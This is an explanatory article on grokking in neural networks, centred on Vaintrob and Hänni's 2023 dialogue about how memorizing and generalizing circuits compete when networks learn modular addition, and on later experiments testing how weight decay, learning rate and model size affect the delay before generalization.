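# Dmitry Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni on grokking, memorization and generalization

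## What grokking is and what the two set out to explain

Grokking is a pattern in neural network training in which a network's performance on examples outside its training data climbs from chance to near perfection, in some cases long after the network has fitted every training example. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the pattern in *Grokking*. In October 2023, Dmitry Vaintrob and Kaarel Hänni, who both study the inner workings of neural networks, published a dialogue about it on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the writing concerns AI safety. They explained grokking as a competition between parts of a network that memorize and parts that generalize, and looked for problems with that explanation.

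### Modular addition and the two curves

Much of the research on grokking uses modular addition, a small task that involves adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, called the task "essentially the fruit fly of grokking" because the networks that solve it are small enough to analyze completely.

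When p = 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112, and 60 + 70 gives 17, because 130 divided by 113 leaves a remainder of 17. The addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries. An experimenter picks some at random as training examples and keeps the rest as test examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained on 30% of the table, about 3,830 sums, which left roughly 8,940 for the test. The network receives each number as a bare symbol, with no hint that 5 comes after 4 or that the symbols stand for quantities. Power and colleagues compared the task to filling in a Sudoku.

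In the networks Nanda and colleagues trained, accuracy on the training sums quickly reached 100% while accuracy on the test sums stayed low. A network in that state has memorized its examples and learned nothing useful about addition, which is usually called overfitting. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

The original report, by Power and colleagues, contains a more extreme case. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on the tables of various operations. Their best-known run used division modulo 97, with half the table for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about 100,000 steps and didn't catch up until close to a million. Practitioners expect small gains in accuracy after overfitting sets in, but nothing on this scale.

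That run shows grokking's lateness better than its suddenness. The climb looks steep in the published graph because the time axis is logarithmic. On a linear axis, it would take up about nine tenths of the graph's width.

Networks generally took longer to generalize when they had less training data. Power and colleagues measured how long networks took to reach 99% test accuracy on one operation, the composition of permutations of five objects. When the training set held around 25 to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point lengthened the median time by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the two curves tended to stay close together and the long wait disappeared. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

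### What happens during training

For each sum, the network produces one score, called a logit, for every possible answer, so there are 113 logits when p = 113. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. If o_c is the logit of answer c, the probability of c is exp(o_c) divided by the total of exp(o_k) over all 113 answers k. The network's answer is the number with the highest logit.

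The loss measures how wrong the probabilities are. For these tasks researchers normally use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 113 answers has a loss of about 4.73, and one that puts 99% on the right answer has a loss of about 0.01. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, whereas loss also depends on how far the right answer's logit is above or below the others. So the loss can keep falling long after accuracy has reached 100%, and the weights can keep changing while the accuracy curve is flat. Nanda and colleagues' finished network had a loss of about 0.00000024.

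Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. At each step, the training program calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss (the gradient) and moves the weight a little that way. The learning rate sets the size of the move. Many experimenters add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Nanda and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, which together shrink each weight by a thousandth per step. A weight therefore stays large only if the gradient updates keep restoring it, so the network drifts towards solutions with small weights. Weight decay is one form of regularization, which is anything that steers training towards simpler solutions.

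A circuit is a part of the network's weights that carries out one identifiable computation. Vaintrob and Hänni's discussion depends on the contrast between memorizing and generalizing circuits. A memorizing circuit helps with only one training example, such as 60 + 70 = 17. A generalizing circuit computes a rule, so it helps with every sum in the table, including those outside the training set. A network could fit 3,830 training sums with thousands of memorizing circuits and still do no better than chance on the remaining 8,940. It could also fit them with a few generalizing circuits, which is what Nanda and colleagues found when they analyzed their trained networks.

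### The dialogue

Vaintrob, who has a background in mathematics related to string theory, now leads the learning theory team at PIRAMID, a research division of Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt, formerly PIBBSS), according to PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID*. Kaarel Hänni has published on combinatorics and on the interpretability of neural networks, the study of what trained networks compute and how. The two have also worked together. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) credits them and Jake Mendel with introducing the problem of how a single-layer network can compute in superposition, that is, while representing more features than it has neurons.

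Their dialogue, *Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, appeared on 29 October 2023, about three weeks after LessWrong announced a format for public conversations. It grew out of a private exchange. The two had been meeting to think about interpretability and toy models, and Vaintrob believed that people in interpretability and alignment were misreading some of the results on grokking, a view Hänni partly shared. Vaintrob had been running experiments on modular addition with Nina Rimsky (now Nina Panickssery), and the introduction describes Vaintrob's views as "almost entirely a result of conversations with Nina". Hänni's views draw partly on earlier discussions with Jake Mendel and Simon Skade.

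The text is exploratory, and both speakers say when they have only skimmed a paper or do not fully understand it. They planned to talk again the following week about topics including double descent (a related effect in which test error falls, rises and falls again), whether the division into memorizing and generalizing circuits holds in larger networks, and any connection with the sudden appearance of new abilities in language models. No second part seems to have followed.

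### Two meanings of one word

Well into the conversation, Hänni noticed that they were using "grokking" differently. Hänni meant a jump from very poor to very good test performance after training accuracy was already perfect, and quoted Power and colleagues in support. Vaintrob had been using the word for any large and sudden improvement on unseen examples, whenever it happened, and conceded that this was non-standard. Vaintrob's meaning can be called sudden generalization, and Hänni's delayed generalization.

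Vaintrob's main reason for the broader meaning was that a network learns a generalizing circuit by the same kind of process whether or not it has finished memorizing, so it makes little sense for the definition to depend on memorization. Under the broader meaning, grokking can happen late but doesn't have to. In most of the networks that Vaintrob and Rimsky trained, the rapid improvement on test examples came long before training accuracy had passed 50%. Nanda and colleagues had seen something similar. When they gave their networks enough data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both losses still dropped sharply after some number of passes through the data. A definition that requires a delay would exclude this kind of sudden generalization.

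Vaintrob also made two claims about usage. One was that the two meanings originally coincided, because the only sudden improvements then known came after overfitting. Power and colleagues' wording gives this some support. Their abstract describes networks "grokking" a pattern and adds that the improvement can happen well past the point of overfitting, as though lateness were not part of the word's meaning. They apply the name to the late improvement itself only further on, in the passage Hänni quoted.

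The other claim, that the broader meaning was becoming more common, looks weaker. In 2022, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues already treated "comprehension" as a separate phase of learning from "grokking". In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) wrote of being able to "eliminate" grokking on algorithmic tasks, meaning they could remove the delay. Pearce and colleagues, writing two months before the dialogue, required the improvement to be both abrupt and late. Tikeng Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025), in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, still define grokking as delayed generalization following overfitting. Vaintrob's argument for the broader meaning doesn't depend on the trend, but the narrower meaning is the safer assumption when the word appears in a paper.

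Whether a claim about grokking is true can depend on which meaning is used. The claim that grokking needs weight decay is false if grokking means sudden generalization. Vaintrob reported that efficiently designed networks for modular addition often generalized at once with no explicit regularization. The claim is more plausible if grokking means delayed generalization, since the networks of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or some other regularizer. Even then there is an exception, because Power and colleagues used Adam, a common training algorithm, with no weight decay for the million-step run on division. The claim that grokking happens only after memorization is true by definition for delayed generalization but plainly false for sudden generalization.

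Hänni suspected that people who write such things mostly have the more defensible reading in mind. Vaintrob answered that some papers explicitly deny that sudden generalization can occur without regularization or without prior overfitting, but he chose not to look for references because he didn't want to shame anyone. It is therefore hard to judge from the dialogue how common the mistake was.

### Questions A and B

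Hänni opened the conversation by asking whether anyone had listed the quantitative facts that a good theory of memorization and generalization should explain, such as how quickly the time to grok grows as the training set shrinks. Vaintrob replied that this involved several largely separate questions and picked out two. Both start from the idea that memorizing and generalizing circuits compete during training.

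Question A asks why generalization sometimes comes after memorization, when two competing processes would ordinarily happen at the same time. Question B asks why generalization comes suddenly. As Vaintrob described it, a network seems to learn a generalizing circuit as a unit. Progress is at first too slow to notice, then becomes faster than memorization, then practically stops once the circuit has grown large. Vaintrob called this a phase transition, borrowing physicists' term for an abrupt change of this general kind. One can ask Question B about training time or about the number of training examples.

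An answer to one question doesn't necessarily answer the other, because a network might generalize late but gradually, as in the division run, or early but abruptly, as in most of Vaintrob and Rimsky's experiments.

Vaintrob was puzzled by "the amount of ink spilled" over Question B, and thought that anyone who accepted that circuits compete already had a "somewhat obvious" explanation of the suddenness. Hänni agreed that B seemed fairly easy, but said they might both be missing what other people found surprising. By the end of the conversation, Vaintrob was less sure that B was easy.

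Question A was the one Vaintrob found interesting. Liu (2023) raised the same question in *Competing Theories of Grokking*, which reduced the existing theories to a single sketch in which some force drives a network from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one. Beside the sketch, Liu wrote "striking delay! why?" If most of Vaintrob and Rimsky's networks generalized without a delay, a good answer has to explain what is different about the networks that generalize late. Vaintrob favoured an explanation involving the learning rate, but was not certain that it was right or the only one.

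## The argument from simple models

Vaintrob and Hänni agreed on most of the competition model. Hänni explained why generalizing circuits should eventually win, and Vaintrob explained why they start slowly.

### Efficiency and warm-up

Hänni's part of the argument is about how much weight a network needs to produce a high logit. A network that memorizes 3,830 sums needs separate weights for each one, whereas a generalizing circuit reuses the same weights for every sum. The generalizing circuit therefore reaches the same logits across the training set with less total weight, and Hänni called it more efficient in that sense. Weight decay favours circuits that produce high logits with less weight, so training should end at a generalizing solution unless it gets stuck at a memorizing one on the way. Researchers at Google DeepMind had published much the same account a month earlier.

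Hänni saw two gaps in this account. It doesn't explain why a network would memorize first, although Hänni added that networks often don't. It also relies on weight decay, and some networks generalize without it.

Vaintrob addressed the first gap by arguing that memorizing circuits are small. Each needs only about one weight to be right, so a network's random starting weights are likely to be close to such a circuit, and training can find it almost immediately. A generalizing circuit needs many weights to be right together. While it is half-formed, it barely lowers the loss, so the gradient barely strengthens it. Vaintrob called this slow early period the warm-up. Generalizing circuits are more efficient once complete, but memorization dominates the gradient early in training.

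On the second gap, Vaintrob suggested that small starting weights can have the same effect as weight decay, because training then reaches solutions with small weights in fewer steps. A reader objected in the comments on *Grokking, memorization, and generalization* that it was hard to see how small starting weights could first let a network memorize everything and then make it generalize. Vaintrob replied that most unregularized networks that generalize do so before they finish memorizing. So the suggestion may explain sudden generalization without weight decay, but it doesn't explain delayed generalization.

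### An illustration

A small calculation, not taken from the dialogue, illustrates how much difference warm-up can make. If a circuit has one weight, w, and its output should be 1, then with squared loss, ½(1−w)², and very small training steps, w grows at a rate of 1−w. Starting from 0, w reaches half its target at about time 0.7.

If a circuit's output is the product of two weights, u and v, and its loss is ½(1−uv)², the gradient on u is proportional to v and the gradient on v is proportional to u, so neither weight can grow quickly while the other is small. If both start at 0.01, the output reaches 1% of its target at time 2.3, 50% at 4.6 and 99% at 6.9. It grows 2,500 times as fast at the halfway point as at the start. A circuit that multiplies three such weights doesn't reach the halfway point until about time 99.

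Hänni had asked Vaintrob which of two accounts of warm-up was right. In the first, the circuit is present in the weights from the beginning and grows exponentially, so it is nearly finished by the time it visibly affects the loss. In the second, training wanders until it reaches a tiny version of the circuit and only then strengthens it. Vaintrob found both plausible and did not choose between them. The two-weight circuit behaves as in the first account.

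So far each circuit has had its own loss, so the two have not competed. Suppose a network has three training examples, a separate memorizing weight for each, and one two-weight circuit that contributes to all three. Without weight decay, the memorizing weights reach about 0.97 and the shared circuit stops at 3% of its target, because there is almost no error left to strengthen it. With 100 examples and no other change, the shared circuit reaches 95%, because every example strengthens it at once. Only the shared circuit helps on unseen examples, so the network memorizes when trained on three examples and generalizes when trained on 100.

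### Whether the suddenness is obvious

Vaintrob began by treating Question B, why generalization comes suddenly, as nearly settled. At the start of training, the changes that would build different circuits conflict and largely cancel out, so the gradient is mostly noise for any one circuit. Once a circuit gets slightly ahead by chance, the gradient points clearly towards it, and this pull strengthens as the network learns more of the circuit, until the circuit is complete. Physicists call this kind of chance selection among equivalent options symmetry breaking. Vaintrob thought that memorizing circuits form the same way, but that each is too small for its jump to show on a graph.

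Later in the conversation, Vaintrob worked out an approximation that undermined part of this argument. The cross-entropy loss on one example is the logarithm of the total of exp(o_k) over all answers k, minus the correct logit. Early in training all the logits are similar, so when there are many possible answers, changing one logit hardly changes the total. The loss over the whole training set is then roughly

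L ≈ C − Σ o(x, y*),

where C is a constant and o(x, y*) is the logit of the correct answer y* for input x. (The dialogue prints a plus sign in front of the sum, which would mean that training lowers the correct logits.) With 113 answers and equal logits, the gradient is −0.991 on the correct logit and +0.009 on each of the others. Early training therefore raises all the correct logits at about the same rate, and no example has to get ahead of the rest.

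Vaintrob thought squared loss was even less favourable to the argument because it pushes hardest on the logits furthest from their targets, which is the reverse of a warm-up. The two-weight circuit in the illustration still warms up under squared loss, because its delay comes from multiplying small weights together.

Hänni pointed out that the conclusion about memorization didn't depend on the approximation. Suppose the gradients from different examples are independent random vectors, and the network has more weights than examples. Then a step along the sum of the gradients lowers the loss on almost every example, so a network with enough weights can memorize its examples simultaneously. For instance, with 100,000 weights and 3,830 examples, each example's own contribution to the sum is about five times the typical interference from all the others combined.

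Vaintrob accepted this and tried to restrict the argument to generalizing circuits. In modular addition, each of these circuits uses one Fourier mode, a single frequency of sine and cosine waves over the numbers 0 to p−1. When p = 113, there are 56 modes. Vaintrob and Rimsky's networks usually represented each number with too few values to hold all the modes, but Nanda and colleagues' network had room for all of them. Even the network Vaintrob showed as an example learned only five modes when it had room for twelve, so lack of space could not fully explain why it learned so few.

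Vaintrob next suggested that regularization limits how many modes a network can learn fully, and that half-learned modes reduce the loss much less than fully learned ones. He noticed that this was circular, because it assumes that a circuit's benefit grows faster than its strength, which the argument was supposed to establish. "I've kind of argued myself into a corner, haven't I?" he wrote, and conceded that Question B perhaps shouldn't count as obvious, though the suddenness still seemed unsurprising to him.

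The product of weights in the illustration could explain the suddenness of grokking, because a product stays negligible until all its factors have grown. Nanda gives a similar explanation, in which parts of a circuit are useful only in combination. Determining whether real circuits for modular addition have this structure requires inspecting them.

### Whether training can get stuck

Hänni's efficiency story assumes that a network doesn't get stuck at a memorizing solution. Vaintrob first said a simple mathematical argument showed that it could get stuck, even with regularization. When Hänni asked to see the argument, Vaintrob replied that the original example didn't work and offered a rough sketch instead.

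In the sketch, the network's total weight is fixed, so strengthening one circuit means weakening another. Suppose the network has found a good memorizing solution, far from any generalizing one. A small change would begin to build a generalizing circuit, but because of warm-up it would gain very little at first. If that gain is smaller than what the network loses by moving away from its memorizing solution, training stays where it is. Vaintrob was not sure how plausible this was in realistic networks. He suspected that Hänni might be right that it happens less than people think, and that the network would eventually generalize even with very weak regularization, though perhaps only after an astronomically long time.

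The three-example network from the illustration can either generalize after a delay or memorize permanently, depending on its shared circuit. If the circuit has two weights, slight weight decay is enough to raise it slowly from 3% of its target to about 67%, where the network fits its examples with the least total squared weight. If the circuit multiplies three weights that start at 0.01, weight decay shrinks it faster than the gradient can build it, and the memorizing solution is permanent. To avoid this, the three weights have to exceed roughly 1 divided by the number of examples. With 3,830 examples that threshold is only about 0.0003, so in this toy case a larger training set makes permanent memorization much less likely.

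### Vaintrob's version of 2025

Vaintrob returned to the subject in a series of posts that began with *The generalization phase diagram* (2025). Hänni had measured a circuit's size by its total weight. Vaintrob instead used its complexity, which is roughly how much has to be specified for the circuit to work, and defined efficiency as what the circuit gains divided by its complexity. His example was a program that conjugates French verbs. If memory is short, a good programmer keeps the subroutine for a class of regular verbs, because it applies to many words, and drops the subroutines that each handle a single irregular verb.

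On this view memorization and generalization are the ends of a spectrum, with no sharp line between them. Vaintrob illustrated the middle of the spectrum with a task in which a program must recognize strings that begin with certain prefixes. With an alphabet of 100 characters, learning one single-character prefix corrects the program's answers on 1% of all strings. Correcting another 1% takes 100 two-character prefixes, and the next 1% takes 10,000 three-character prefixes. Each stage is less efficient than the one before, so it looks more like memorization.

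A later post in the series describes a network as a "bucket of circuits" and applies the idea to modular addition, assuming that the network trains on the whole table. Ignoring constants, memorizing one sum takes a circuit of complexity 1 and gains 1/p², because the table has p² entries. A generalizing circuit has complexity p and gains 1, because it helps with every entry. *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* gives some experimental support for the complexity of p, reporting a measure of complexity that grows in proportion to p in networks that generalize. At p = 113, a generalizing circuit is 113 times as complex as a memorized sum and gains 12,769 times as much, which makes it 113 times as efficient.

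Because the model separates a circuit's cost from its efficiency, it can describe both learning and tempering, a procedure Vaintrob also considered that gradually adds noise to a trained network. Learning mostly favours circuits with a low cost, so the network memorizes sums first. Tempering removes the least efficient circuits first. These are also the memorized sums, so the network should forget them first too.

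This gives a neater answer to Hänni's question about why memorization comes first, but it makes grokking harder to explain. If learning simply went from low-cost circuits to high-cost ones, a large network would memorize its entire training set before it started learning the rule, and would then have almost no error left to learn from. Vaintrob acknowledged in a footnote that, taken literally, the model predicts that networks with many more weights than they need will memorize everything and never grok. He also warned that cost and gain do not determine how long a circuit takes to learn. Two tasks can have circuits with the same costs and gains, yet one can take far longer because its circuits don't build on anything the network has already learned. The 2025 model is therefore more useful for predicting what noise will remove than for predicting when a network will generalize.

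### Two mathematical treatments

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel address Question B in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). Vaintrob recommended the paper in the dialogue but said he didn't completely understand it. They analyze wide two-layer networks with squared loss and weight decay. Training adds random noise at every step and continues until the network reaches equilibrium, when its statistical properties have stopped changing. They vary the amount of data, the noise or the width of the network, and training time does not appear in the result.

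Vaintrob and Hänni compare the way neurons learn modular addition to water vapour condensing into droplets. The penalty on a Fourier mode's weights grows with their square, while the benefit to the network's fit grows with their fourth power. When the weights are small, the penalty exceeds the benefit, so neurons stay near zero. As the noise falls, a second state with large weights becomes equally probable, and some neurons switch to it, like the droplets, while others remain near zero. In a calculation with p = 401, this mixed state begins when the noise parameter falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175, and the network's error drops by 30% in between.

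This supplies a version of what Vaintrob's argument lacked, a reason for a half-formed circuit to be worth less than its share of a full one. It holds for squared loss, where he expected suddenness to be harder to explain. But it doesn't address Question A, why generalization sometimes comes late. A network at equilibrium has already trained for as long as it needs, and the modular addition model trains on every sum in the table, so it has no unseen examples. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that one of their approximations removes the gap between training and test performance.

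*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) addresses Question A. Musat assumes squared loss, very small training steps, very weak weight decay and a network that already fits its training data perfectly. Such a network usually has many ways to fit the data. Musat proves that training then moves it among these solutions in whichever direction shrinks the weights fastest.

The simplest example is a network that learns addition from the single sum 1 + 1 = 2. It multiplies its two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂ and adds the results, so any weights that total 2 fit the training example. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights reach roughly (0, 2) within about ten steps. Over the next few hundred steps, weight decay moves them to (1, 1), the smallest weights that fit the example, and the network then adds any two numbers correctly. Musat also simulated modular addition with p = 37, using equations that kept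 the training loss at exactly zero. Test accuracy stayed at chance for the first 500 steps and was perfect after about 2,000.

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves a similar result that also covers the earlier phase, in which the network fits its data. The slow phase begins after a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay, so halving the weight decay roughly doubles the wait. This explains how a long delay can arise without any change in the training loss. Neither proof applies directly to most of the experiments on modular addition, which use cross-entropy loss. With that loss, a network that classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by increasing its weights indefinitely, and Boursier and colleagues' assumptions exclude this. They note that delayed generalization can occur without weight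 decay in such classification tasks, but they know of no such case in regression, where the network has to match numerical targets.

Both proofs also leave open why a network would start from a memorizing solution, and why smaller weights should generalize better. In Musat's example, the correct rule happens to have the smallest weights. If the rule had been "double the second number", the same training example would still have fitted, since twice 1 is also 2. The network would have come close to the right answer, (0, 2), within ten steps, and weight decay would then have moved it away.

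In *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) show how much can depend on this match between the rule and the measure of size. They study noiseless linear regression with far more inputs than examples and a true rule that uses only a few of the inputs. They construct a family of measures of the weights' size and take the solution that each measure favours. All these solutions fit the training data almost perfectly, but those on one side of a threshold recover the rule exactly, while those on the other side predict no better than a model that always answers zero.

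## What training experiments show about the delay

If a generalizing circuit prevails over memorization because it needs less weight, the outcome should depend on the size of the training set. Each extra example increases the weight needed to memorize the data but not the weight needed to implement the rule. Memorizing should therefore need less weight when there are only a handful of examples, and the two should need equal weight at some critical dataset size. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, drew this conclusion from an account very close to Hänni's and tested it at Google DeepMind, mostly on addition modulo 113.

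### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues first used one-layer transformers to measure how large the weights must be to reach a given logit by memorizing and by generalizing. They trained some networks on random answers, which follow no rule, so that the networks could only memorize. To get networks that only generalize, they trained others on large parts of the table and checked that the rule produced nearly all of the logits. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same logit, but the generalizing networks did not. The weight size needed also varied a good deal with the random starting weights, and some memorizing networks needed smaller weights than some generalizing ones.

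The theory also predicted that a network could lose a rule it had already learned, which nobody had reported. If the network continues training on fewer examples than the critical number, memorizing them again takes smaller weights than using the rule, so weight decay should remove the rule. Varma and colleagues trained networks on the whole table and then continued on only part of it. When that part was small enough, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, an effect they called ungrokking. The networks saw no new examples, so new data had not overwritten the rule. As the theory also predicted, the number of examples at which accuracy collapsed did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

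Near the critical size, the two kinds of circuit should be about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture. To look for this, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks, each on 1,500 to 2,050 sums. At least six ended with clearly partial generalization, or semi-grokking, and one of them reached 83% test accuracy. Another network, trained on 1,532 sums, reached about 55% after 8 million passes through the data, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%.

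These results are good evidence for Hänni's claim about efficiency, but weaker evidence on Question A. In a simulation, Varma and colleagues made each circuit's strength a product of two numbers, as in the two-weight illustration, and gave the generalizing circuit a smaller starting value. Generalization came late, but the delay disappeared when both circuits started equal. The simulation confirms that slow learning produces a delay, but Varma and colleagues assumed the slowness, and they list its cause among the puzzles they leave unsolved.

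### Weight decay

Vaintrob called it a "persistent myth" that grokking in modular addition needs explicit regularization, and cited the DeepMind paper by Varma and colleagues as one example. That was unfair, because they say the biggest limitation of their explanation is that grokking also happens without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself has an effect similar to weight decay's, but weaker.

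Vaintrob's main evidence was his work with Rimsky. Regularization improved some of their networks but was almost never necessary, and some networks in which they froze certain layers did better without it. Hänni pointed out that much of the disagreement comes from the two meanings of "grokking", since most of these networks generalized before they had finished memorizing. Vaintrob cited experiments by Thilak and colleagues and by Gromov as examples of delayed generalization without weight decay.

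Vaintrob also relied on *Omnigrok*, in which Liu and colleagues argue that networks generalize when the overall size of their weights lies in a moderate range, the "Goldilocks zone". A network that starts with very large weights can fit its training examples without the weights changing much in size, but it generalizes only after weight decay has slowly shrunk them into the zone. This delay disappears when the network starts with small weights.

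Later experiments complicate this account. *Deep Grokking* (2024) compares two networks of the same depth trained on different amounts of data. Their weights shrank along nearly the same smooth curve, but the networks generalized very differently. According to *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), Golechha observed grokking on handwritten digits and film reviews without weight decay, while the weights were growing. Grokking therefore doesn't always require the weights to shrink.

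In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) varied weight decay while holding other settings fixed. They trained networks on addition modulo 97, using only 20% of the addition table because larger fractions removed the delay. The results for a simple four-layer network are below, with the last column calculated from their figures.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Mean delay (steps) | Weight decay × delay |
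|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | – | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

At a weight decay of 0.002, the networks failed even to memorize. Below that, the last column is nearly constant, so halving the weight decay roughly doubled the delay. Boursier and colleagues proved the same relation for a different loss. This relation implies a delay of about 2 million steps at a weight decay of 0.00001, five times as long as Manir and Rupa trained. The failures to generalize at weak decay are therefore what a very slow process would produce, and they do not show that generalization was impossible.

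Manir and Rupa conclude that grokking occurs only within a narrow range of weight decay. Their transformer results support only the lower limit of that range. No transformer generalized at 0.01, but the mean delay was shortest, at 24,000 steps, with a weight decay of 5.0, the strongest setting they tried. They did not train either kind of network without weight decay.

They found some support for *Omnigrok*. Five networks of equal width generalized when their typical weight had shrunk to between 0.016 and 0.025, even though their delays ranged from 12,000 to 180,000 steps. Each network was trained only once, and the result does not establish that the shrinking caused the generalization.

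### Learning rate and optimizer

Vaintrob's favoured answer to Question A concerned the size of the training steps. Vaintrob reported that in the experiments with Rimsky, Adam did much better than stochastic gradient descent, a plainer method that estimates the gradient from a random batch of examples at each step. A large learning rate also did better than a small one with proportionally more steps, so the learning rate affected more than the speed of training. Networks trained with small steps were more likely to settle on memorizing solutions. Learning rates of 0.1 or more sometimes produced generalization immediately, and the best rate depended on the architecture and on p.

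Vaintrob reported these observations informally, without counts of runs or accuracy figures, so it's hard to say how large or consistent the effect was.

The proposed cause is that large steps make some solutions unstable. Suppose the loss near a solution is ½hw², where w is the distance from the bottom of the valley and h is the valley's curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If η is 0.1 and h is 5, each step halves the distance. If h is 25, each step multiplies it by −1.5, so the network overshoots further each time and leaves the valley. This instability occurs when h exceeds 2/η. Training near that limit is at the "edge of stability", a term Vaintrob took from a paper by Cohen and colleagues. If memorizing solutions lie in narrow valleys and generalizing ones in broad valleys, a large learning rate favours generalization.

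Vaintrob connected this with the "slingshot mechanism", which Thilak, Littwin and colleagues proposed in 2022. They had found repeated cycles of instability, visible as spikes in the loss, late in training with optimizers such as Adam. These cycles often accompanied grokking when there was no explicit regularization. Vaintrob admitted to not fully understanding the theory behind them.

Hänni restated the idea in terms of randomness. In a network that has memorized its examples, the gradients for different examples point in different directions, so a step that helps with one sum can hurt performance on another. A generalizing circuit helps with every sum, so its gradients mostly point the same way. Training on random batches therefore disturbs a memorizing solution more than a generalizing one. Vaintrob accepted this summary.

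However, random batches cannot be essential to the delay or to its end. Varma and colleagues used the whole training set at every step and still observed delayed generalization. Most of their experiments had no slingshots either. Manir and Rupa also trained on the whole set, and their simpler networks generalized late without Adam. The overshooting in the calculation above needs no randomness, so these results do not rule out that part of Vaintrob's explanation.

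Nanda noted that 32-bit rounding also caused loss spikes in his experiments. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, and the loss of his finished network was only twice that gap. A spike at such a low loss may therefore come from rounding rather than an escape from a memorizing solution.

Hänni guessed that efficiency is the main cause of most generalization that comes long after memorization, whatever the optimizer, though several unrelated processes might produce the same curves. The experiments without Adam or random batches favour this guess. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), by Barak, Edelman and colleagues, supports Vaintrob's view. It studies networks learning parity (whether certain input bits contain an odd or even number of 1s), and was the only work Vaintrob knew that carefully tried very small steps. As he recalled it, small networks more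 or less generalized with such steps but most of the examples did not, and larger steps often did better even after adjusting for training time.

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, provides numbers that bear on the claim. Kataria tried 384 combinations of task, network width, training fraction, learning rate and weight decay, with one run of up to 150,000 steps for each. The networks had two hidden layers and trained on the whole training set at once, with Adam. Of the 356 runs that didn't break down, 297 reached 95% test accuracy. For those runs, the number of steps this took was roughly

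T ∝ H^−0.27 · D^−2.04 · η^−0.50 · λ^−0.64,

where H is the width, D the fraction of the table used for training, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. Doubling the training data cut the time to about a quarter, while doubling the width cut it by only a sixth.

If the learning rate only changed how fast a network moved along a fixed path, doubling it would halve the number of steps, and the exponent relating steps to learning rate would be −1. Vaintrob reported that large steps were better than small ones after adjusting for training time, which would require an exponent steeper than −1. The exponent of −0.50 is shallower. Doubling the learning rate cut the number of steps by about 29% instead of half, so learning rate multiplied by steps rose by 41%.

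This counts against a general version of Vaintrob's claim, but not conclusively, because the formula leaves out the 59 runs that did not generalize in time, and his claim was partly about which networks generalize at all. Among Kataria's runs with a weight decay of 0.1, fewer than 60% generalized, and whether they did depended on the learning rate. With a weight decay of 1 or more, nearly all generalized at any learning rate. So step size may matter more when regularization is weak, which would also fit Vaintrob and Rimsky's experience.

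### Timing the race

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) is the most direct test of the idea that memorization and generalization race each other. Song and Ye trained small transformers of many sizes on half the table for division modulo p and measured two times for each size. The generalization time is how many epochs (passes through the training data) a network takes to reach 99% test accuracy. The memorization time is how many epochs a network of the same size takes to fit an equally large set of examples with random answers. Their main comparison covered ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten random seeds for each combination of prime and size.

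The smallest networks learned neither the training examples nor the rule. Somewhat larger ones generalized with no delay, even though many had enough capacity to memorize the whole training set. As networks grew, the time needed to memorize and the time needed to generalize both fell, but memorization time at first fell much faster, so networks beyond a certain size memorized first and generalized afterwards.

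Song and Ye compared the network size at which the two times cross with the smallest size at which all ten seeds generalized late. Across the ten primes, the two sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but the delay consistently began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing size. Knowing the prime as well as the crossing size did not detectably improve the prediction of where the delay began.

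For these networks, the answer to Question A is therefore that generalization comes late when a network is large enough to memorize quickly. This might also explain why Vaintrob and Rimsky, who favoured compact designs, saw so little delay, but Song and Ye did not test those designs.

The result has limits. Song and Ye counted a network as delayed if it generalized even one epoch after memorizing. In the cases they re-ran as a check, the shortest delay among the seeds was never more than 16 epochs, compared with thousands in Nanda's networks. They therefore located where a delay begins but did not explain why some delays become so long. They also measured training accuracy while dropout, a form of regularization, was randomly switching off parts of the network. When accuracy was measured at the end of each epoch with dropout off, memorization appeared two to fourteen times faster, which would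 move the crossing point. The generalization time and the delay also come from the same test curves, so they are not fully independent.

Song and Ye also fitted a formula to each time:

generalization time ≈ 8.02 × 10⁸ · p^−0.452 · P^−1.11

memorization time ≈ 2.94 · e^(15.5f)

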